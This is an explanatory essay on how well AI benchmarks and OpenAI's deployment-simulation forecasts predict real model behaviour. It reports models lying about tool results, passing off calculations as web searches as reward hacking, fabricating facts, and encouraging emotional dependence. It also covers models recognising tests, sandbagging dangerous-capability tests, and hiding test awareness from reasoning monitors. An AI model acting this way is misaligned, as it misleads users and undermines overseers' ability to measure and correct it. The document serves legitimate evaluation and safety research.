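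A benchmark can be worth running even if it differs from real use in some respects. A bad result on a simple safety test is usually more informative than a good one. For example, if a chatbot readily explains how to make nerve gas when asked directly, its developer has learned enough to delay the release.

### What the scores have in common

Good results require more care than many benchmark makers take. Bean and colleagues, a group led from the Oxford Internet Institute, reviewed 445 benchmarks from the proceedings of leading AI conferences and found that only 16% came with statistical tests when comparing models. On a benchmark of 500 questions, the difference between 80% and 83% is 15 answers, and without a test the reader can't tell whether the higher-scoring model was just lucky. Roughly half of the benchmarks were meant to measure something abstract, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness",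 without a clear and uncontested definition. And 38% reused material from older benchmarks or exams, which models may have seen in training.

These figures describe benchmarks in academic papers, so they don't show how carefully a company builds its internal tests. They also don't show that half of the scores are useless, because a score may predict something useful even if a vague definition makes its meaning unclear.

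Benchmark scores do predict other benchmark scores. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected the public results of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Less than a quarter of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a published score. They found that two numbers per model account for over 90% of the variation between models on the benchmarks those models share.

In outline, the method first converts each score p, written as a fraction, to ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It then assigns two numbers to each model and two to each benchmark. To predict a converted score, it multiplies the model's first number by the benchmark's first number, multiplies their second numbers together, and adds the two products. For example, if a model has the numbers 2 and 0.5 and a benchmark has 0.6 and 0.8, the sum is 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6, which converts back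 to a score of 83%. A computer finds the numbers that best fit the known scores and uses them to predict the missing scores.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos could predict a model's other benchmark scores from only five, with a median error of 3.93 points. When they fitted the method only to older models and tested it on 27 newly released ones, using five scores from each, the median error was 4.83 points. This is quite accurate, given that running the same benchmark with different software can change the score by more than five points.

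A company that publishes 40 good scores has provided much less evidence than 40 independent tests would, because the scores are correlated. The most valuable benchmarks for finding risks are the ones whose scores can't be predicted from the others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos still see a use for the rest, because running a benchmark also shows where a model fails.

The result also shouldn't be extended to safety tests, because most of the scores come from mathematics, programming, agent tasks and general knowledge. An error of four points also hardly matters for a maths score of 70%, but it would hide the difference between a chatbot that violates the rules in 1% of replies and one that does so in 5%.

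### A contest with public and hidden tests

A more demanding check is whether the system that does best on one set of tasks also does best on new ones. Researchers could test this in a contest for AI agents that look after industrial equipment. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026), from an IBM-led group, analyses the results. All the entrants used the same language model. On the planning track they improved how the agent planned its work, and on the execution track how it carried out a fixed plan.

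Teams could submit up to 50 times and see their scores on 11 public scenarios. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden scenarios with new types of equipment. They compared the two rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if the order is reversed. The correlation was 0.69 for planning and −0.13 for execution.

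The second figure is uncertain because only 13 of the 149 registered teams had execution entries to compare. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, which is too wide to support Patel and colleagues' claim that public execution scores "carry no signal about hidden performance". *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with the same lead author, more cautiously calls the result "suggestive only".

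The small number of scenarios is an even bigger problem. The leader on the public execution scenarios fell from 72.73% to 45.45%, but with 11 scenarios that is only a drop from eight successes to five. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time will typically score about 15 points above or below that on 11 scenarios by chance. The 13 teams had only five different public scores. If the teams were similar in ability, chance alone could have changed their order, however realistic the scenarios were. The contest therefore shows that a small public leaderboard is a poor basis for choosing an agent, but leaves open whether a large one would be too.

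On the planning track, the ranking changed less, but the average score fell by 11.3 points. One reason could be that the organisers picked each team's best public result. The best of many attempts is usually partly luck, which doesn't carry over to new scenarios. The new equipment may also have been harder to plan for. The organisers changed the scenarios and selected the entries at the same time, so we can't separate the two explanations using the contest results.

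*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes a better check, which is to compare a benchmark's ranking with rankings on unseen scenarios of the same kind, on scenarios about other equipment, and on reworded requests. By the paper's own standard, its objection to current leaderboards would fail if the correlation reached 0.85 on at least two of the three. The team has not yet run this study. Even a benchmark that passed would have predicted only other benchmark results, since all three comparisons use prepared scenarios.

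### Benchmark scores and office work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has compared benchmark scores with work its own staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It grades a model's output by the same standards as an employee's. A score of 100% means Epoch would be content to automate the task.

Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a single index. At first, models that scored about the same on the index also did equally well on the office work. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that both models met 65% of the office work's requirements on average. The next versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were also roughly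 level on the index, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Astra again averaged 65% on the office work, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models she tested met the standard for employees.

An employer who looked only at the index would have had no reason to prefer either model. One possible explanation is that the index averages out opposite strengths. In the earlier pair, GPT-6 Astra was ahead in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Hong and colleagues add that benchmark makers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and that companies sometimes train their models for the benchmarks.

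This result comes from one organisation and five categories of task, and the 17-point gap might be smaller or reversed in another office. The average also doesn't measure how much of Epoch's work AI can do, because Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered, which keeps the average down. For example, when Fable 5.1 became able to make acceptable basic charts, Epoch removed that task from the test and began to use AI for it.

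The individual failures may be more useful than the averages for studying risk. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. An agent could not make this mistake on a benchmark with a prepared experiment and a fixed answer.

### Ceiling and floor

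The same two models finished in the opposite order on another test. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They wanted to measure both what each model can do every time (its floor) and what it can do at least once (its ceiling).

The tasks form 136 families of four similar prompts, and each model answered every prompt six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four drawn at random are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model that gets five of the six right has a single-attempt accuracy of 83%. Its ceiling, the chance that at least one of the four is correct, is 100%. Its floor, the chance that all four are correct, is 33%, because 5 of the 15 possible draws leave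 out the wrong answer. Kelly and colleagues calculate the floor for a whole family by multiplying the floors of its four prompts, which gives the chance that 16 answers in a row are correct.

| Model | One attempt | All four attempts at the same prompt | All 16 attempts in a family | At least one of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 100% |
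| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 99.3% |

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 attempts had to be correct. The stricter standard also turned small differences between models into large ones. For example, Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 grew from 6.6 points to 29.4.

Some of this is arithmetic, since any error rate looks worse when a single mistake fails the whole family. Whether 16 is the right number depends on the use. The first column gives the error rate for someone who asks one question, while the third is more relevant to a company that automates a process with 16 such steps and has nobody checking them.

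The table also shows whether a model fails the same prompts every time or only sometimes. GPT-6.2 Astra mostly fails the same prompts every time, so requiring four correct answers to a prompt instead of one hardly changes its result, and asking again won't help. The drop comes from requiring success on all four versions of a task. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model always failed and half from prompts that it failed only sometimes.

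A task's exact wording or image can greatly affect whether models get it right. In one family of spatial reasoning tasks, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three versions had only 11 wrong answers in total. A benchmark with one version of each task could easily have included an easy one and missed the weakness.

These failure rates overstate how often models fail simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model in an earlier group had failed it. People also did less well than the exam's name suggests. Human testers working without tools answered 90.8% of the final starting prompts correctly, which is below the leading models' accuracy on a single attempt. Nobody tested whether a person could get 16 right in a row.

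Test settings can also affect the floor. When Gemini 4 Carbon used more computing time to reason before answering, its score on all 16 attempts rose from 63.1% to 80.5%, while its ceiling stayed near 100%. A company that relies on a score from the highest setting but deploys the model at a lower one may get a much less reliable system than it expected.

### Warm models and the choice of benchmarks

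A developer who compares two versions of a model can also miss a serious fault by choosing the wrong benchmarks. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real chatbot conversations and had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content. They trained five language models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

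The warm models made more mistakes on all four subjects. Ibrahim and colleagues summarise the difference as 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average in their main analysis was only 7.4 points. The average rose to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France was London, and to 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion. The upper end of the range is therefore not typical, but an increase of 7.4 points is still serious because it made errors about 60% more common on average.

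The warm and original versions did about equally well on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning. The only clear exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Both versions refused harmful requests at similar rates on AdvBench, a safety benchmark. A developer who ran only these three benchmarks would probably have released the warm models without noticing the problem.

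To check whether any additional training would do similar damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on cold replies instead. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, so warmth itself is the likely cause. Companies that sell warm chatbots may train them differently, so the effect in commercial products could be larger or smaller.

Benchmarks can detect this kind of fault, as they did here. Three of the four sets of questions came from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, which other researchers had already published and used widely. Ibrahim and colleagues added sentences to them about the user's feelings and beliefs, which any developer could do. But good answers to MedQA's exam-style questions don't guarantee that patients who consult the model will make good decisions.

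The study shows a danger in predicting scores to save money. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, so anyone who predicted their medical scores from those two benchmarks would have wrongly expected no change. Predictions based on past models work as long as new models have the usual mix of strengths. Training for a particular personality can change that mix, so developers most need to run the other tests after such training.

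### Contamination, faulty scoring and attempts to fix them

Contamination occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data. Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions, but 20% of the questions on a benchmark were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 68%, which is higher than a better model that can answer 65% of new questions and had none of the benchmark in its training data.

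A developer could train a chatbot to refuse a safety benchmark's published prompts without making it any safer on others. The 38% of benchmarks that reuse old material are at higher risk of contamination, but that figure doesn't measure how many scores contamination has distorted. Outsiders usually can't inspect a company's training data.

Kelly and colleagues found a related problem that is easier to observe. In 8% of the wrong answers, models overlooked a changed detail and solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Some gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after its key condition had changed. These models had probably learned the riddle in training, and on a benchmark with the original wording, their answer would have counted as evidence of reasoning.

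Tests of agents have more elaborate scoring rules, which leaves more room for mistakes. The organisers of the industrial contest meant similarity in meaning to count for 10% of the score on each track. But they scored it from 0 to 1 and the other components from 0 to 100, so it contributed at most 0.05 points. With the intended scale, the first two teams would have swapped places. Patel and colleagues recalculated the result with 80 combinations of scale and track weights, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them. The formula also gave the public scenarios twice as much weight as the hidden ones, which rewarded teams for performance on scenarios they had been able to practise.

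Agent benchmarks also often use another model as the judge. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites an industrial benchmark on which the model's agreement with other raters was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Human experts' agreement with one another was 0.74 to 0.82. Another agent benchmark, Gaia2, avoids this problem by comparing the agent's actions with a sequence that people approved in advance. On 450 human-labelled cases, 99% of the runs this check accepted were correct, and it accepted 95% of the correct runs. The check is better suited to tasks with a known solution than to a research plan or a conversation with someone in distress.

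The usual remedy for contamination is to keep the prompts secret. Kelly and colleagues have published only 112 of their 544 prompts, and MLCommons has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. But outsiders can't check hidden prompts for errors or bias, and must trust the people who wrote them. Nor are the prompts fully secret, because a company that runs its model on its own servers receives them whenever someone tests it. Replacing the prompts regularly limits this leak, but then a change in a model's score may be due to the new prompts. To find out whether it is, testers have to run an older model on the new prompts as well.

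Other remedies deal with benchmark design. Bean and colleagues turned the faults they found into a checklist for benchmark makers. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes a similar project, BenchRisk, which grew out of MLCommons' trial version. While building the trial version, its makers listed problems that could give people a false sense of safety, along with any solutions they had adopted. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on these problems for version 1.0 and added many others to the list, including some for which nobody had a solution.

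Benchmark makers can use a checklist to make sure they define harmlessness and report margins of error, but this won't make a model behave the same way in a test as in use. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. To tell whether systems with better scores cause less harm, benchmark makers also need records of what people asked real systems and how the systems replied.

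## Replaying real conversations, and models that recognise tests

ChatGPT's users supply OpenAI with such records every day. In June 2026 OpenAI described how it tests unreleased models on them, and a longer paper by Williams and colleagues followed in July. The method, called deployment simulation, takes its test questions from these records, so nobody has to write questions for the test. Unlike ordinary benchmarks, it also produces forecasts that the company can check after the release.

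### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI wants to know how often GPT-5.4 will lie about what its tools returned, while the public is still using GPT-5.2. It proceeds in five steps:

1. From recent conversations with GPT-5.2, the company draws user messages at random and cuts each conversation off there.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply in a copy of the product's software, with tools such as web search.
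3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the company's list.
4. The company adds any new kinds to the list and fixes the instructions by which another model will grade each one. The share of replies that this grader flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader goes through real conversations with GPT-5.4, and the company compares the results with its forecasts.

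Because the instructions are fixed in advance, the company can't redefine a lie after seeing the results. But both counts in the final comparison come from the same grader. If the grader misses half of all lies, it will probably miss about half both before and after the release. The forecast would then look accurate even though both numbers were about half the true rate.

### Four releases and three hypotheses

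Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, help with violent crime or encouraging a user's emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to be working in the background.

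The team compared replay with two simpler ways of forecasting. The first used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real user messages that have made earlier models misbehave. Models fail on these far more often than in ordinary use, so the team had to convert the scores. For each of the nine harmful-content categories where this was possible, it fitted a line relating the logarithm of the test score to the logarithm of the real failure rate for three earlier models, then used the line to predict GPT-5.4's rate. The second was to assume that the new model would fail exactly as often as its predecessor.

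The team preregistered three hypotheses, publishing them before seeing the data. It expected replay to beat both the predecessor's rates and the challenging prompts. It also expected no new kind of misaligned behaviour to occur in more than about 0.003% of replies.

Williams and colleagues preregistered two sets of forecasts. They registered the first on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts, which OpenAI did not have when it decided to release the model.

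### How the forecasts did

The simplest thing to forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common from one model to the next. In the categories that both methods covered, there were 13 cases in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremist content. No model produced any in response to these prompts, so the test could not predict a direction, and the team counted that as wrong. Without extremism, replay was right in nine cases out of ten and the challenging prompts in seven. When smaller changes are included, replay was right in 20 cases out of 27 and the challenging prompts in 16.

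OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 for the rates themselves, based on 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates also give a median error of about 1.5, but assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2 gives about the same error. The table shows some of the forecasts as rates per 100,000 replies.

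| Failure | Forecast from replay | Rate of GPT-5.2 | Actual rate of GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

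Replay correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. It also predicted a large fall in the rate of fabricated facts, but that rate rose.

For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the actual outcome. If a forecast gives the failure a probability p and the grader finds K failures in N replies, the penalty is −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N. This score gives the most weight to common failures. Fabricated facts were nine times as common as calculator hacking, so their forecast added more to the total penalty, even though it was only 2.5 times too low and the forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low.

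Averaged over the 20 categories, replay did slightly worse than assuming no change, so the data did not support the team's first hypothesis. Replay did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only three of the nine stable ones. Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to a fairly constant error in the simulation, which matters most where the old rate was already a good guess. A developer can't use replay for the changing categories and old rates for the others, because nobody knows before the release which ones will change.

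Replay did better than the challenging prompts in six of nine categories. To see whether luck could explain this, the team took the nine differences in penalty and reversed their signs in all 512 possible combinations. Replay's advantage was at least as large as the real one in only 24 of them, which gives a p-value of 0.047. But that figure comes from revised forecasts. The forecasts from 6 March, the only ones made before the release, gave 0.13, which is weak evidence of any advantage. The revised forecasts first gave 0.006, before the team corrected a mistake that had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were. Since the team found the mistake after seeing the outcomes, it does not present the result as confirmation of its hypothesis.

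The prediction about new kinds of misbehaviour held up, as the audit of GPT-5.4's conversations found nothing new. The team assumed that its audit would catch any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. In 700,000 real replies, a behaviour with a rate of 0.003% would appear about 20 times, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The team could check the audit's sensitivity on only one known case, calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

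### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 did a sum but presented it as a web search, is an example of reward hacking, where a model learns to do something that earns a good score in training but is not what its developers wanted. A user who asked for 17% of 2,340 could well get the right answer but would be misled about where it came from. The rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was higher than that of any other misaligned behaviour in the releases OpenAI studied. Replaying GPT-5's conversations could have exposed it, even though they contained no examples, because GPT-5.1 wrote new replies to the same messages.

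The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would be about six times rarer in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5.2, but it became three times more common. A developer who relied on this forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

Such errors have two likely causes. The copy of the product may differ from the real one, or users may have changed what they ask. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until they had real conversations with GPT-5.4 and then had GPT-5.4 replay those too. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference in failure rates had to come from the copy of the product or from chance. They then measured the effect of the change in conversations by comparing these replays with GPT-5.4's replays of the GPT-5.2 conversations.

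The test environment caused most of the very large errors. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main problem was that the test software and the live product generated replies differently, and reports that OpenAI has since fixed this. Only forecasts for a later model can show how much the fix helped.

Changes in the conversations will be harder to deal with. For a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week within one release than it changed between releases. The change between releases was larger only for the most variable categories. OpenAI may have caused some of the weekly variation, for instance by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. Whatever the cause, forecasts become outdated quickly. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January,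 and the period for checking the GPT-5.4 forecasts began on 12 March, so even the newest conversations were almost six weeks old by then. Williams and colleagues now think more recent ones might have been better.

### Coding agents and their tools

A chatbot's reply depends mostly on the conversation, while a coding agent's next step also depends on files, servers and the output of its last command, and a single task can involve hundreds of commands. Suppose testers use GPT-5.5 to replay a task in which GPT-5.4 edited a database. The database has changed since then, and if the testers let an unreleased model edit the live version, it could cause the damage they are trying to predict.

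OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools. When the agent issues a command, the simulator writes a plausible result. OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from its own employees. The simulator had access to a record of the original task, past commands and their results, and read-only network services. It also had a copy of the code from the time of the task, in which it could actually run many commands.

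To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed a judge model a real ending and a simulated one for the same task and asked it to pick the real one. A perfect simulation would fool the judge half the time. The simulation fooled it 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all of them. The team had improved the judge and the simulator in turn over eight rounds, which made the judge harder to fool. But both were based on GPT-5.4, and a stronger judge might still notice differences.

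When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, it misbehaved about as often as it had in real work, so the environment was good enough to test a model that OpenAI had already deployed. The replays forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the published results don't compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's behaviour in real work. The method's accuracy for a new coding agent is therefore still unknown.

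### What outsiders can do without private data

An outside auditor has no access to ChatGPT's conversations. To find out how much this matters, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors had free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. (Both are above the median of 1.5 because the average gives more weight to large misses.)

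WildChat was less useful for comparing models. When the team used it to predict which of two models would do better in a category, the prediction was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor could use WildChat to learn roughly which failures are common, but should not use it to choose between two similar models.

Outsiders also usually can't see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers. When Williams and colleagues hid this from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1. The difference was not statistically significant, but there were only a few categories to compare, so the loss could still be real. To make forecasts before a release, an auditor also needs access to the unreleased model. WildChat may work better for OpenAI's models than for other companies' models, because its users were talking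 to ChatGPT.

### Uses that are missing from the records

Even OpenAI's own sample excludes ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attached files, and everything that reaches the models through other companies' software. If a state agency built its benefits chatbot on GPT-5.4, OpenAI's forecasts would not reflect the residents' questions, so the agency would have to replay its own conversations.

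A new ability creates a bigger gap. When a company first lets its chatbot send emails, no past conversation includes a reply to an email that the chatbot sent. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method works when a model's abilities change suddenly. The method also cannot find very rare failures, so OpenAI still uses red teaming and hand-picked prompts to look for them.

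*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes LURE, a method that combines the two approaches by replaying an AI agent's real work and adding a test request at the end. This lets the tester choose the hazard while keeping the realistic setting, but the model may still recognise the added request as a test.

### How easily models recognise tests

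Realism matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it, which people often confuse. There is strong evidence that models recognise many tests, but much less consistent evidence that this recognition changes their behaviour.

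OpenAI measured how well GPT-5.2 recognises tests by giving it complete records of conversations and tasks and asking whether each came from real use or from a test. The model classified 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The conventional tests included mathematics problems, programming tasks and scenarios that give a model a reason to deceive its users. GPT-5.2 relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Some of its mistakes about real conversations were understandable, because people test ChatGPT informally and ask it for help with school assignments.

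The replay result is encouraging but comes from an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations that were originally with GPT-5.2. Before a real release, the new model has to continue conversations with an older one, whose replies may not sound like its own. GPT-5.2 also only had to tell tests from real use in general. OpenAI did not show it a replayed reply next to the original and ask which was which, although it did make this kind of side-by-side comparison for the coding tasks.

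In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models similar questions about 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. A score of 0.89 means that the model will rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 89% of the time. Among the closed models, the newest from each company scored highest. The study builds on 2025 work by Needham and colleagues, who used 1,000 records from 61 sources and found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' work.

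The scores depend heavily on how the tester asks. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about records from two benchmarks of programming and office work. It almost never classified the records as tests when asked about the motive for the interaction, but it classified about nine in ten of the same records as tests when asked where they came from. A developer who asked only about motive would have concluded that the benchmarks were very realistic.

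How real a conversation looks also depends on which model wrote the replies. All the models that Li and colleagues used as judges rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those with other models. The difference between model families remained even after they regenerated up to nine of the last messages. A deployment simulation regenerates only one reply, so how much a conversation looks like a test to the new model could depend partly on the style of its predecessor.

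Questioning a model afterwards also can't establish what it recognised while it was working, an objection that *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) makes to all methods of this kind. The question may raise a suspicion the model would not otherwise have had, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly.

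### Suspicious surroundings and suspicious tasks

Better simulations can keep models from recognising some tests, but not all. The UK's AI Security Institute tested four models for a tendency to sabotage research on AI safety. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute first built an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The institute summarised ordinary tasks its staff had given to the real Claude Code and ran them in the imitation. Asked which of two records came from the imitation, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right only 62% of the time.

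The same imitation was much less convincing when the task gave the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research. In some scenarios, for example, the model had to help change the behaviour of a model that would replace it. Few users ask for anything like that, so a model could reasonably suspect a test however realistic the files and commands looked. Souly and colleagues argue that the model's behaviour in the test would still be representative, because it would probably be just as suspicious if a company really gave it such work. This holds only if the company's real tasks resemble those in the test.

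They found no sabotage by any of the models. But they note that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident of not being caught, and it would not have that confidence in a test it recognised.

### What models write about being tested

Some models mention, without being asked, that they may be in a test. Across all of the institute's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without a separate reasoning stage and in 36.3% with one. A pre-release version of the newer Claude Opus 4.5 did so in only 12.7% and 17.1%. These lower rates don't mean that Opus was worse at recognising tests. When Souly and colleagues asked the models directly, Opus was slightly better than Sonnet at telling the sabotage tests from real use.

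Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the same gap in six open-weight models, whose internal activations anyone can inspect. They used a linear probe, a simple formula that turns a model's activations into a score, to separate test prompts from WildChat messages. The probe's AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. However, the models rarely wrote anything about a test, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of honesty questions contained no sign of it. Prompts with more test-like probe scores were hardly more likely to produce such remarks, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model.

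The probe may partly measure differences in style and subject between benchmark questions and chat messages, rather than awareness of being tested. A model needs to represent those simpler differences to answer well. But Heidari and colleagues did show that the direction they found is connected to what models write. In three of the four models they tested in this way, pushing the activations towards the test-like side made the models remark on testing more often.

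Developers nonetheless often count such remarks, because they are easy to find. GPT-5.2 wrote that somebody was testing its alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of its runs on alignment tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. OpenAI also counts metagaming, which includes any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want to see. Metagaming occurred in 62% to 76% of runs on alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. For both measures, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

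In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection compares how often its open-weight model Beam mentioned being tested in safety tests and in replies to WildChat prompts, which served as a public substitute for real traffic. The rates were similar except in jailbreak tests, where Beam sometimes wrote that the user was attempting a jailbreak. Reflection considers this potentially useful, since a model that notices a jailbreak may be better at resisting it. It also warns that a model's failure to mention a test is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested. The comparison can therefore reveal that a test is artificial, but similar rates do not show that a test is realistic.

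According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

### Whether behaviour changes

Researchers have found that models can behave differently when they recognise a test, but the size and direction of the change vary. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports that altering models' internal activations to make them more or less aware of a test significantly changed how safely they behaved, and that the effect differed between models. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that awareness of testing had already influenced the results of some alignment tests. But adding or deleting a remark about testing in a model's reasoning often changes its answers very little. The answer may have been determined before the model wrote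 the remark.

A model's behaviour may also depend on what it thinks the tester wants to know. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026), one model was much more likely to comply with requests when it wrote that its abilities were being tested than when it wrote that its limits were being tested. Most studies would count both remarks as evaluation awareness, so an average could hide two opposite effects. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds only a weak link in open models between detecting a test and behaving differently. A developer therefore can't correct a safety score simply by subtracting an amount for awareness.

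Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model might misbehave in a simulation because it has worked out that nobody will suffer the consequences.

For tests of dangerous abilities, the main concern is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. If a developer will add safeguards to a model that passes a test of knowledge about biological weapons, the model could avoid them by giving wrong answers on purpose, and it would still have the knowledge. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers could miss dangerous abilities before release for reasons like this. Replaying ordinary conversations would hardly help, because few of them involve such knowledge. Sandbagging could also distort the measurement of evaluation awareness, since a model might pretend not to recognise a test. Li and colleagues did not check for this, and they know of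 no earlier work that did.

Reflection instead tried to induce sandbagging and tested whether another model could detect it from the written reasoning. The detector was highly accurate for Beam, which shows that this kind of monitoring can work when a model writes down what it is doing. Reflection could not induce enough sandbagging in a comparison model, GLM-5.3-Flash, to calculate a score.

### Reasoning that the grader can read

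Replay depends on the same condition. OpenAI's grader counts a fabricated fact when the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not. If a later model stopped indicating this in its reasoning, the measured rate would fall even if the model misled users just as often. The forecast and the check after release would probably both miss this, because they use the same grader.

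Experiments with specially trained models show how this could happen. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to write code in a slightly different style when a task looked like a test. They regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of testing. The models still used the different style more often in tests, which shows that removing mentions of testing from a model's reasoning need not remove the behaviour. Because researchers had trained the behaviour in on purpose, the result does not show that commercial models recognise tests without saying so.

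OpenAI reports that in 10.3 of every 100,000 real replies, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. For GPT-5.4 the rate was only 2.2, close to the 2.7 forecast from replayed conversations. But OpenAI can't tell from these rates whether GPT-5.4 suspected a test less often or just wrote about it less.

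## Silent trials, in which nobody acts on the output

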